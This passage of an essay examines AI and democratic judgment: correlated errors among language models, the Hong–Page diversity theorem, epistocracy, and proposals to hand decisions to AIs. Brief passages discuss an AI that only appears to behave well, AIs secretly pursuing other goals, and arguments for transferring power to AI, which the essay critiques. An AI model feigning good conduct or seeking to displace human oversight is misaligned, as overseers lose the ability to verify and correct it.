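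People's influence on the models is easier to see. Across five subject areas, people's biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the obvious explanation is that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, asking a model for a second opinion is a poor check on mistakes that the public already makes.

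### How much agreement is too much?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges how researchers measure excess agreement. Any such measure needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models choose at random among the wrong answers. But two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more than this baseline predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards and allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed.

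Adjusting for question difficulty creates a problem, because researchers usually infer difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them almost disappeared, but they reappeared when the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether one leaderboard shows monoculture, meaning excess similarity between models, and conclude that the other shows some.

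Kohli partly avoids this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagree. Difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions, and at most about a third in a finer analysis of all the sets. However, a sentence that people find easy may still be hard for a language model.

Adding similar judges to a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most of them make, whether it comes from their training or from the question itself. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because new training data might fix a blind spot but can't supply evidence that nobody has.

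### Many voters, few advisers

If millions of citizens, the officials who serve them and the parties competing for their votes all consult the same two or three similar models, their judgment can become concentrated even while power remains legally dispersed. In the opinion-leader model, this can happen with little reliance on AI. Suppose all voters have the same AI adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and each follows it in one decision out of five. If voters would be right with probability 0.6 on their own, a very large independent electorate would almost never err, but the advised electorate errs whenever the AI does, 10 per cent of the time. If they would be right with probability 0.45, the same advice raises the majority's accuracy from nearly zero to 90 per cent.

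The adviser could therefore greatly improve a poorly informed electorate while making its millions of votes almost redundant. Whoever shaped the adviser's answers would have great influence over elections without holding any office. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises a similar concern, that when a few models become the main channel for knowledge, authority over what people learn shifts to a few dominant institutions.

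Separate offices may also stop working as checks on each other. A minister might ask one model whether a bridge design is safe, and the opposition might ask another. If both models have learned the same mistake, the opposition's agreement will look like confirmation. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user can't tell a unanimously right panel from a unanimously wrong one, and cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent. Constant agreement is a reason for suspicion, because if 20 independent advisers were each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two would disagree with the rest in about 61 per cent of cases.

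Uniform advice has advantages. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms collectively chose the best applicants when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but more alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the promise of more consistent decisions in hiring, lending and criminal justice. Consistency is valuable when similar cases deserve similar treatment, but it removes the independence between errors that a majority vote relies on.

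*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) cites a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, that democracy needs diverse content as well as formal access to information channels. By the same reasoning, a choice of five chatbots does little to keep judgment dispersed if all five give the same answers. The argument's weakest point is that it depends on how far people follow those answers, and Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters did.

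### Restoring independence

Of the ways to reduce shared mistakes among models, separate training data has the clearest theoretical support. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a learning method that misjudges a particular person with probability q. If developers train t models on independent samples, the probability that all of them misjudge that person is q to the power t, so three models with q = 0.2 fail together 0.8 per cent of the time. Retraining on the same sample helps if the failures come from randomness in the learning method, but it can't help if the sample contains nobody from a rare group, because every model then lacks the same evidence.

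Commercial models are far from this ideal. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) finds dependence among 18 models from six families. It suggests overlapping training data, similar methods of shaping behaviour and training one model on another's output as possible causes. Buying from different companies helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal states. How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation, so a more independent but less accurate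 checker may be no improvement.

Using different models still works better than asking one model repeatedly. Li and Hai found that repeated answers from the same model were almost perfectly correlated, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling one model to use different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But mixing models of unequal accuracy usually made the majority vote less accurate than the best model alone. Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation among a panel's nine judges to about 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5.

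Different incentives might also help, though none of these experiments isolates their effect. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that models trained on overlapping data and for similar objectives may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. Companies training their models to please the same customers have a reason to produce similar advisers even if their data differ.

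An easier safeguard is to have people form a judgment before they consult anyone. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes this for AI reviewers. They would record their assessments before seeing each other's, and would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Research on social influence supports the idea, but it remains a proposal. If human voters formed their judgments privately first, an adviser would not influence their initial vote, though the news they had all read still would. An assembly could vote once before its members consulted an AI and again afterwards. If the majority changed sides after everyone had asked the same model, the second vote would mostly reflect that model's answer.

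## Diversity of methods and the Hong–Page theorem

A vote can only choose among the options on the ballot, so someone has to find good options first. Another argument for involving many people is that a mixed group is better at finding them. People who approach a problem differently tend to get stuck at different points, so one may be able to improve on another's best solution. The argument relies on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and look for solutions. Differences of sex, race or class count in this argument only if they come with differences in thinking.

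*Copy or collaborate?* models problem solving as hill climbing. A climber who sees only the nearby ground and always walks uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, even if a much higher one lies beyond it. That hilltop is a local optimum, a solution the searcher can't improve with any step they know. Another searcher who knows different steps may improve it.

### The model and its assumptions

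Hong and Page (2004) turned this idea into a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They proved that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individual performers. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, such as designs for a petrol engine valued by their efficiency. From any starting solution, a solver either moves to another or stays put. Its ability is the average value of the solutions where it stops, across all starting points. When one member of a team gets stuck, another takes over. The team stops only when no member can improve the solution.

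The main assumptions are:

- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and one solution is the best.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population can improve it.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible states and three solvers. Romaniega, a mathematician, also studied how likely Condorcet's theorem is to apply.

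| State | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75, while the other two average about 0.69. Starting at a, solver 1 moves to b and stops, and a copy of solver 1 would get stuck there too. But solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d. Together, solvers 1 and 2 reach d from every starting point. Solver 3 has the same average as solver 2 but adds nothing to solver 1, because it has no move that solver 1 lacks. A solver's value to a team therefore depends on the other members and can't be determined from individual test scores.

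Romaniega says that no group could outperform solver 1 without including it. That is wrong if performance means average value, as it does in the theorem. Solvers 2 and 3 together stop at c from every start except d, which gives them an average of about 0.81.

The theorem is about very large groups. Suppose an organiser draws solvers at random from a few types, with unlimited copies of each, and each draw yields the rarest type with probability m. At any solution short of the best, at least one type can make progress, so the probability that all n members of a random team are stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so a large enough random team is almost certain to find the best solution. The organiser then draws a separate, much larger pool and picks its n best members. If the pool is large enough, all n will be copies of the single best type. Copies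 get stuck in the same places, so this team does no better than one of its members, which by assumption sometimes fails to find the best solution.

In a computer experiment, Hong and Page also arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had an ordered list of three step lengths of up to 12 places, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.5, while teams of the ten best averaged 92.6. With teams of 20 the gap halved, partly because the top 20 were more varied than the top ten. Choosing at random sacrificed little individual ability in this experiment, because the solvers were so similar. In one typical run, the best of them scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

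### Averaging predictions

In the relay model, people build on each other's work. When they only average their guesses, a different result applies, which Hong and Page call the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the predictions

Suppose three officials predict that a bridge will cost 80, 110 and 125 million dollars, and it costs 100 million. Their average prediction is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, with an average of 375. The predictions have a variance of 350, and 375 − 350 = 25. The crowd did better than any of the three officials. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd always does at least as well as its members on average, though it may do worse than the best of them.

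Under the formula, a more varied crowd can be less accurate. If the third official had predicted 170 instead of 125, the variance would have quadrupled to 1,400, but the average individual error would have risen even more, to 1,800, and the crowd's squared error would have been 400 instead of 25. Changing one person's prediction usually changes both the variance and the average individual error, so increasing the variance doesn't necessarily reduce the crowd's error. Variety helps when it puts people's mistakes on opposite sides of the truth. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page has also written that it makes little sense to choose the group with the largest diversity.

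### Landemore's argument for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made the best-known argument for democracy based on these results. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she calls the collective intelligence of a people "democratic reason" and says it depends on individual ability and the group's cognitive diversity. Including more people tends to bring in more ways of seeing a problem. If diversity matters more than ability, then, other things being equal, a more inclusive group will make better decisions.

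In Landemore's account, democratic decisions have two phases. During deliberation, people identify problems and propose solutions, so the theorem about problem solvers applies. They then vote by predicting which proposal will work best, so variety in their predictive models helps. Two voters who judge a presidential candidate, one on social policy and the other on fiscal policy, tend to make different mistakes. Such differences can noticeably improve the judgment of even a group of three, whereas the main benefit in Condorcet's theorem, as Landemore notes, comes with very large numbers. Landemore accepts that majority rule will amplify errors if voters are both inaccurate and alike, but thinks this unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent.

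Landemore illustrates deliberation with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts lead the others to re-examine the evidence and acquit a defendant they had been ready to convict. The example is fictional, and it supports a unanimity requirement rather than the majority rule Landemore defends. The other jurors have to listen to the dissenter because the verdict must be unanimous, whereas under majority rule they could have convicted at once.

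Landemore argues for including everyone, rather than a few people chosen for their variety, because nobody knows which problems a country will face and so nobody can know in advance whose ways of thinking will be useful. On this view, including everybody is the easiest way to make sure those ways of thinking are present. Landemore calls this step "Numbers Trump Ability". When a whole population can't deliberate together, Landemore would choose representatives by lot, since a random sample preserves more of the population's variety than an election does.

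### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem does little more than restate its own assumptions. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she explains the proof with a die whose faces stand for six types of solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one of each type, and the six together always find the best solution. In 10,000 throws, the best type will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the "fifty best" are all identical. The theorem then compares a team containing every type, including the best, with fifty copies of the best type, so it isn't surprising that the complete team wins.

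Thompson also found a mistake in the original statement. Hong and Page had required only that some solver move away from each inferior solution. If two solutions are equally good, one solver might move from the first to the second and another might move back, without anyone finding a better one. Page replied that the condition was meant to require an improvement. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn considers Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and suggests a rule for breaking ties. Romaniega answers that such a rule can choose between two equally good solutions but can't lead the group to a better one. Page's stronger condition rules out the counterexample and repairs the theorem, so the mistake is not serious.

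The charge of triviality is more serious, because if the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, a defender of the theorem needs evidence that the assumptions hold. An easily proved result can still be useful, and the four-state example shows how a weaker solver can help a stronger one. But the theorem doesn't answer Hong and Page's opening question of whether a firm with 1,000 applicants should hire the 20 who scored highest on a test or 20 chosen at random, because real applicants don't come in unlimited copies and the top 20 would be 20 different people. Page accepts, in a passage that Romaniega quotes, that with only 15 candidates, the best ten should beat a random ten.

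Romaniega also objects to the assumption that copies add nothing, since 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would divide a hard problem among themselves. The assumption is less strange for AI, because developers can copy a model exactly and its repeated answers tend to contain the same errors. But copies of a model can still split up a task, which the theorem's copies can't do.

### Diversity or randomness?

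The computer experiment doesn't depend on unlimited copies, so it might support the claim even if the theorem doesn't. Thompson reproduced its result with step lengths of up to 20, but thinks the random teams won because they were random. Randomness often improves algorithms, and the teams Thompson built with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random team.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defends diversity as the explanation, but argues that whether it explains the result depends on how one measures it. Hong and Page's score compares two solvers' lists position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different even though both solvers try the same three steps. But a team stops only where none of its members' steps leads higher, so its possible stopping points depend on how many different steps its members know between them. In the sample teams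 that Thompson printed, the ten best solvers had only ten different step lengths, and three of them used the same three numbers in different orders. The ten random solvers had 19 of the 20 possible lengths. A point higher than 19 others chosen at random has an average value of about 95, compared with about 92 for a point higher than ten others. Singer therefore seems right about this experiment, because the random team had more ways to keep going.

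The theorem still can't explain the result. From the second-highest point on the circle, a solver can improve only if the highest point is within the next 20 places, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. Otherwise every solver is stuck there, which violates the theorem's assumption that some solver can always find an improvement.

### When expertise wins

On the random circle, the value of one point does not help predict the values of the points around it, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. Patrick Grim, Singer and other philosophers repeated the experiment on smoother landscapes, where similar solutions have similar values. With everything else unchanged, teams of the best performers did better than diverse teams. When the researchers gave the solvers a larger pool of methods to draw on, diverse teams regained the advantage. *Diversity and Democracy*, a paper by Holman,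 Berger, Grim, Singer and colleagues, criticises the use of the original result to argue for democracy over government by experts.

Whether experts resemble each other also depends on the problem. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a random group is likely to be more varied than a group of experts when the landscape is rugged enough and there are many possible search methods. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Since governments face both smooth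 and rugged problems, the models can't support a general preference for either experts or random citizens.

### From a diverse team to a whole electorate

An electorate may do no better than a diverse team, even when that team beats a team of experts. The philosopher Aaron Ancell argues that Hong and Page's results don't show that democracy is better than every non-democratic alternative, and that they suggest some alternatives would do better. One reason to think so is that, in the model, extra members add nothing once a team has every useful method, so a ruler could appoint a small council of people who think in different ways. Landemore's point about unpredictable problems is a fair reply if the ruler picks the members, because the ruler may leave out a way of thinking that later proves essential. It is less effective against a council chosen by lot, which could advise the ruler without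 having any power to decide.

Adding members can also do harm if some of them make solutions worse. Romaniega proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem by changing the assumptions. In the able group, nobody ever makes a solution worse, and somebody can always improve it, although the members think much alike. In the diverse group, the members can together suggest every possible improvement, but one member makes one particular solution worse. The able group always reaches the best solution. The diverse group sometimes gets stuck, because deliberation ends in deadlock if one member makes a change and another immediately reverses it.

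This result depends largely on the rule about deadlock. If the diverse group could continue after a disagreement, it would eventually get past its one mistake and reach the best solution too. Romaniega offers the theorem only to show that Hong and Page's framework yields opposite conclusions under equally plausible assumptions, not to describe politics. But the theorem does show that a group needs some way to reject bad contributions. Landemore relies on deliberation for this and says that an uninformed participant will at most delay the conclusion, which is close to assuming that nobody makes a solution worse.

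In defence, Landemore argues that people can recognise a good answer even if they couldn't have found it. In the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, about 90 per cent of people get the answer wrong on their own, but about 95 per cent see that the solution is correct once someone explains it. This is good evidence for her claim about puzzles with a short proof, but a proposed pension reform has no such proof, and its effects may take decades to appear.

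The assumption of a shared value function is also harder to defend in politics than in engineering. If one person thinks a tax cut improves matters and another thinks it makes them worse, they may undo each other's work indefinitely, however well they reason. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* relaxes the assumption and finds conditions under which scientists with different standards reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same standards. Landemore treats the model as an idealisation that deliberately sets aside deep conflicts of value. The model therefore applies best to disputes about means, where people agree on what counts as success.

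### How people argue in groups

Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022), in *Analytical Democratic Theory*, try to make progress by finding out when real groups reason well. They think that sceptics such as Caplan rely on outdated psychology and that defenders of democracy expect too much from deliberation. They start from experiments on argument, which show that people look for reasons that support their own side but are better at judging other people's arguments, and partly change their minds when those arguments are good. A group whose members disagree can therefore divide the work, with each side making its own case and testing the other's.

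This account predicts that the same biased people will reason well in some groups and badly in others. If everyone starts on the same side, nobody has a motive to look for flaws in that side's arguments. Social pressure can also silence people who do see them. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants sometimes went along with a group's obviously false answers. Farrell and colleagues note that practically nobody did so when they could answer privately. A private ballot before discussion would therefore preserve some of the disagreement that the discussion needs.

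Farrell and colleagues doubt that the benefits keep growing as groups get larger. Landemore suggested that if 12 jurors are smarter than one, 41 or 123 would be smarter still. Research on real juries qualifies that claim, and Hong and Page themselves later predicted that a larger group won't necessarily solve problems better. Farrell and colleagues propose to follow the example of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied when communities succeed or fail at managing shared resources. Their approach is still a research programme, and a country can't yet use it to decide how large its assemblies should be. But they want to learn which arrangements let a good argument change a decision, whereas Hong and Page's model assumes that good arguments will.

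### Could people still help a superhuman solver?

An AI can be much better on average than every human at solving problems and still benefit from human help. Suppose a superhuman solver joined the four-state example and reached d from every state except b, where it got stuck. Its average would be 0.875, far above solver 2's 0.69. Yet solver 2 could still move it from b to c, and from there the superhuman solver would reach d.

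The argument fails if the AI never gets stuck. Thompson points out that a solver that checked all 2,000 points on Hong and Page's circle would always find the highest one, and no team could improve on it. A government can't check every possible policy, so an AI would need some other way to find the best one.

The argument also fails if the AI gets stuck only where everybody else would be stuck too. A solver that could take all 20 steps on the circle would still usually be unable to leave the second-highest point, but the other solvers couldn't help because it could already take every step they could. To make human solvers redundant, an AI needs to make every improvement that people could make from the places where it stops, which is a much weaker requirement than perfection. An AI trained on a vast amount of human work might come close to meeting it in some fields well before it does in others.

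One could test this by seeing whether people can improve any of an AI's best solutions. The judges would need a measure of success independent of the AI's own opinion, and would have to repeat the test on new kinds of problem. Repeated failure would be evidence that people can't improve the AI's solutions to problems of that kind. If people did find improvements, other AI systems might find them too, although models with the same blind spots would help less.

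Even if people can improve an AI's solutions, they may not need votes or vetoes to do so, because a ruler or an AI could invite suggestions and keep the final decision. The model supports more than consultation in one respect, because no member of a team can end the search while another can still improve the solution. Neither a ruler who can close the discussion at any time nor a majority that can call a vote guarantees this.

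## Rule by a single better judge

Anyone who values dispersed power only for the decisions it produces has to say what should happen if one judge decides better than everyone else. The epistocratic challenge is a short argument:

1. What matters about political decisions is that they are correct.
2. Some judge decides correctly more often than any wider group would.
3. People can find out who that judge is.
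4. Therefore that judge should rule.

Weighting votes by each voter's log-odds of being right would give such a judge a very heavy vote, but not sole power, as long as enough other voters made independent mistakes. The challenge depends on the judge outperforming even the best combination of everybody else. Its third premise often goes unstated, but nobody could act on the other two without it.

### Five bad juries

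In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) considers the philosopher Jason Brennan's defence of epistocracy the most compelling. Brennan imagines five murder trials. The first jury ignores the evidence, the second weighs it by wishful thinking or conspiracy theories, and the third tries hard but can't follow the case. The fourth convicts because it dislikes the defendant's race, religion or party, and the fifth because it took a bribe. All five defendants deserve a retrial, which suggests that defendants have a right to a competent jury. Brennan thinks that electorates often have the same faults, so citizens have a right to a competent electorate too.

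Brennan discusses several ways to give more knowledgeable people more political power. Voters might have to pass an exam, or better-educated people might get extra votes. A council of people who had passed a test might be able to veto laws but not make them. In a "simulated oracle", those who passed would also vote on behalf of people from the same demographic group who had failed.

All these schemes leave power with a fairly large number of people, and the jury argument gives no reason to concentrate it further. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, but not to the best jury in the country. Similarly, if an electorate is competent enough, letting it decide doesn't violate anyone's right to competent decisions, even if a better judge exists. The case for a single ruler needs the stronger premise that a more accurate judge should always replace a less accurate one.

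### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund rejects that premise while accepting that some people judge better than others. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares rule by the wise with interference in someone's private life. A woman who manages money better than her neighbour may not take over the neighbour's bank account, even if the neighbour would end up richer. Parents, however, may overrule a young child. Estlund infers that superior judgment can justify interference only if the person interfered with falls below some threshold of competence and the interference prevents sufficiently serious mistakes.

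In a democracy, people are still subject to the power of others, since everyone has to obey laws that other people voted for. But citizens have the same legal powers over each other. Estlund calls this symmetrical subjection and suggests that people may have a right not to live under the asymmetrical kind.

That right might not rule out epistocracy. People's claim to be left alone is strongest in choices that affect only themselves, but a vote affects everybody. Estlund therefore concludes that democrats must answer the argument from unequal competence, even if their own case for democracy doesn't depend on it producing good decisions.

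On this account, a superhuman AI would greatly widen the gap in competence but would not make voters less competent, so its arrival would satisfy only one of Estlund's two conditions. Voters could still fall below the threshold if decisions became harder, for instance because technology was changing too fast for anyone to follow.

### Finding the experts

Kogelmann's more practical objection concerns whether anyone could identify the right rulers. Brennan defines a competent voter as someone who reasons well and knows enough about current events and social science. An electorate like that could still vote for racial segregation, so Kogelmann adds moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it to the requirements. An exam can test most of these at least roughly, but not motivation, because people who want the vote will say they always try to act justly, whether or not they do.

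Officials might look for an outward sign of good motives instead, such as volunteering. When the scheme starts, most volunteers may well be public-spirited. But once volunteering helps people get a vote, others will volunteer for that reason alone, and volunteering will no longer reveal much about anyone's motives. Kogelmann expects the same to happen with any other sign. The argument depends on many people being willing to go to such trouble for one vote among millions. Kogelmann makes this plausible by comparing voters to sports fans, who spend a lot of time and money supporting a team without affecting the score.

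Brennan replies that most people already vote for what they believe is good for the country. According to Kogelmann, the studies behind this claim mainly find that material self-interest explains little. In some of them, party loyalty and racial prejudice explain much more, and neither is a moral motive.

Brennan concedes part of the demographic objection. He expects that in the United States today, the people who passed an exam would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and employed men. If they voted for their own interests, their knowledge would do little to help anyone else. In the 2020 American election, 58.4 per cent of eligible non-white voters cast a ballot, compared with 70.9 per cent of eligible white voters. Under universal suffrage, even a group with low turnout has some protection, because politicians know it might turn out next time, but citizens excluded by an exam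 would lose that protection.

Kogelmann doesn't claim to have shown that epistocracy would do worse than democracy. Excluding ignorant voters removes some sources of injustice, but the comparison depends on how often injustice happens under each system, and nobody has the evidence to judge that.

One of Kogelmann's own replies shows why a sole ruler is riskier than an educated electorate. The philosopher Piero Moraro argues that people vote more selfishly as the electorate shrinks, because each vote is more likely to decide the outcome. Kogelmann answers that, in an experiment, a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the outcome was low enough for some otherwise selfish people to vote morally. Millions of exam-passers would each have a far smaller chance. But in a council of nine, each member would decide the outcome 27 per cent of the time if the others voted at random, and a sole ruler always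 decides it. Concentrating power therefore makes the ruler's motives more important, and an exam can't test them.

### When the better judge is an AI

Donahue claims that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail against a superior AI, and this is plausible for some of them. The demographic objection is much weaker against an AI, and officials would not need to sort millions of citizens into competent and incompetent.

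The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that even some defences of democracy based on equality may fail against an AI ruler, because, unlike a dictator, it would not live among the people or enjoy social privileges. Lechterman concludes that if such a ruler reliably produced better results, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard a transfer of power as a moral obligation. A much milder proposal, replacing at least some politicians with AI, has some popular appeal. In a 2021 survey by IE University, 51 per cent of Europeans and more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported it, but only 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons did.

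Donahue's own objection is that AI rule would leave a people too little chance of collective moral achievement. Citizens who campaign against an injustice and vote to end it achieve something they would not have achieved if an AI had ended it for them. The objection is not epistemic, because it applies even if the AI decides correctly. An instrumentalist could reply that the victims of the injustice would rather have it end sooner.

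Kogelmann's objection is harder to dismiss than the demographic one. Even if we define the AI as the better judge, we still have to find out whether a particular system is one. An AI may answer questions about ethics very well and still not act on the answers. If its developers reward the outward signs of good conduct, they may get an AI that only appears to behave well, much as officials who rewarded volunteering would get people who volunteered because they wanted power.

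### Whether politics has a part that AI can't do

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts that a system fitting Donahue's definition is possible. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2024), he says that some things are beyond AI in principle, although most discussions assume that it could govern with better data and more computing power. In his view, people and machines decide in very different ways, and people have their greatest advantage in the strictly political part of politics.

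Some budget choices might belong to that part. A town can estimate how many patients a new clinic would treat and how many readers a library would attract, but no calculation settles how much the town should care about each.

Innerarity's claim that people have an advantage over AI on such political questions is hard to defend unless those questions have better and worse answers. If they do, researchers could look for the advantage, and a future AI might overcome it. If they don't, people can't be more accurate than an AI, and the second premise of the epistocratic argument fails for those questions. That would be a good reason not to give those questions to an expert of any kind, but it would also mean that nobody could defend voting on them by saying that majorities tend to be right.

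### The case for a handover

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, takes the opposite view of moral questions and thinks AI may eventually answer them better than people can. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, he recommends that people eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments.

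The essay gives three reasons for preferring AI decision-makers. Developers can try to give AIs virtues such as compassion, whereas evolution did not select people for virtue. AIs could also become much more intelligent than people, and they could decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that nearly every past society committed great wrongs without recognising them, and suspects that present societies are doing the same, for example by ignoring the suffering of wild animals.

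The handover would require strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. They should have stable preferences, be better at philosophy than the best human philosophers, and not want to fix their present values forever. They should also have made good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company, and then spent time advising people on important decisions.

Keeping people in charge with AI advisers would be safer in some ways, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would ignore the advice they most needed. They tend to accept the moral reforms they mind least, so the remaining errors would be the ones they least want to correct. The essay compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would not improve Carlsen's play.

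Whether a veto helps depends on how well people can recognise the AI's mistakes and how much harm those mistakes would do. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If people block half of the wrong decisions and 2 per cent of the right ones, they stop 50 mistakes but also 198 good decisions. The veto is then worth having if a mistake does at least four times as much harm as blocking a good decision. If people can't tell the two apart and block 2 per cent of both, a mistake would have to do at least 99 times as much harm. A veto over declarations of war might be worth having even if people can't recognise mistakes, while a veto over routine regulations might not be worth having even if they catch half of them. This difference doesn't show up in chess, where the most a bad move can do is lose the game.

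Readers who commented on Forethought's website raised other objections. One posted an AI-written objection that philosophers can't design a test for moral truth when they don't agree on the answers. Another argued that whoever could rewrite the AIs' values would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that the owners could make them virtuous to encourage the handover and take control afterwards. That seems right, because AIs that are virtuous at the handover offer no protection if someone can still change their values.

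A third reader noticed a tension in the conditions. People are supposed to check that the AIs broadly share human values, but the point of the handover is that the AIs may discover that human values are wrong. The essay even lists holding moral views that people don't hold as a sign of philosophical ability. Yet an AI with bad values would also hold such views, and someone who can't follow its reasoning can't tell whether they come from philosophical ability or bad values.

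Bentham's Bulldog isn't certain of success. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, a follow-up essay, gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. It adds that even if AIs didn't find them, they would probably come closer than people.

### How good AI judgment is now

Forecasting gives the clearest evidence about AI judgment on public affairs, because events eventually show who was right. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, people and AI systems answer the same questions, such as who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 edition and an AI came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer edition and AI systems held five of the top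 ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance.

A contest with many entrants rewards luck as well as skill, so comparing teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

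| Period | Professionals' lead over the bot team, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

People did slightly better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different set of questions and reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of prediction.

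AI has therefore caught up with some of the best human forecasters in about a year. AI epistocracy requires AI to be better than any human individual or group, and it hasn't yet shown that it is. But the trend gives no reason to expect it to stop at parity.

Governing also requires forecasts that can seldom be checked. A minister wants to know what would happen if parliament raised the pension age and what would happen if it didn't. Parliament will do only one of these, so the forecast for the other can never be tested. Even the forecast for the option it chooses is hard to check, because pensions depend on many things besides the law. An excellent record of forecasting elections and share offerings is some evidence of skill at comparing policies, but only indirect evidence.

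### Questions with no answer key

AI has made its fastest progress where someone can check the result. Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

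This gives some support to Innerarity's view that people keep an advantage where there is nothing to calculate, but only weak support for a permanent limit. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Part of the difference may also come from training, since it's easier to reward a model for good work when a computer can recognise it.

The reviewers could reject those papers because they knew more about research than the agents did. Once an AI surpasses its reviewers, it becomes harder to tell whether a rejection means they found a mistake or missed the point. Landemore's point that people can recognise answers they couldn't have found helps little here, because a judgment about how to weigh the interests of future generations can't be proved correct.

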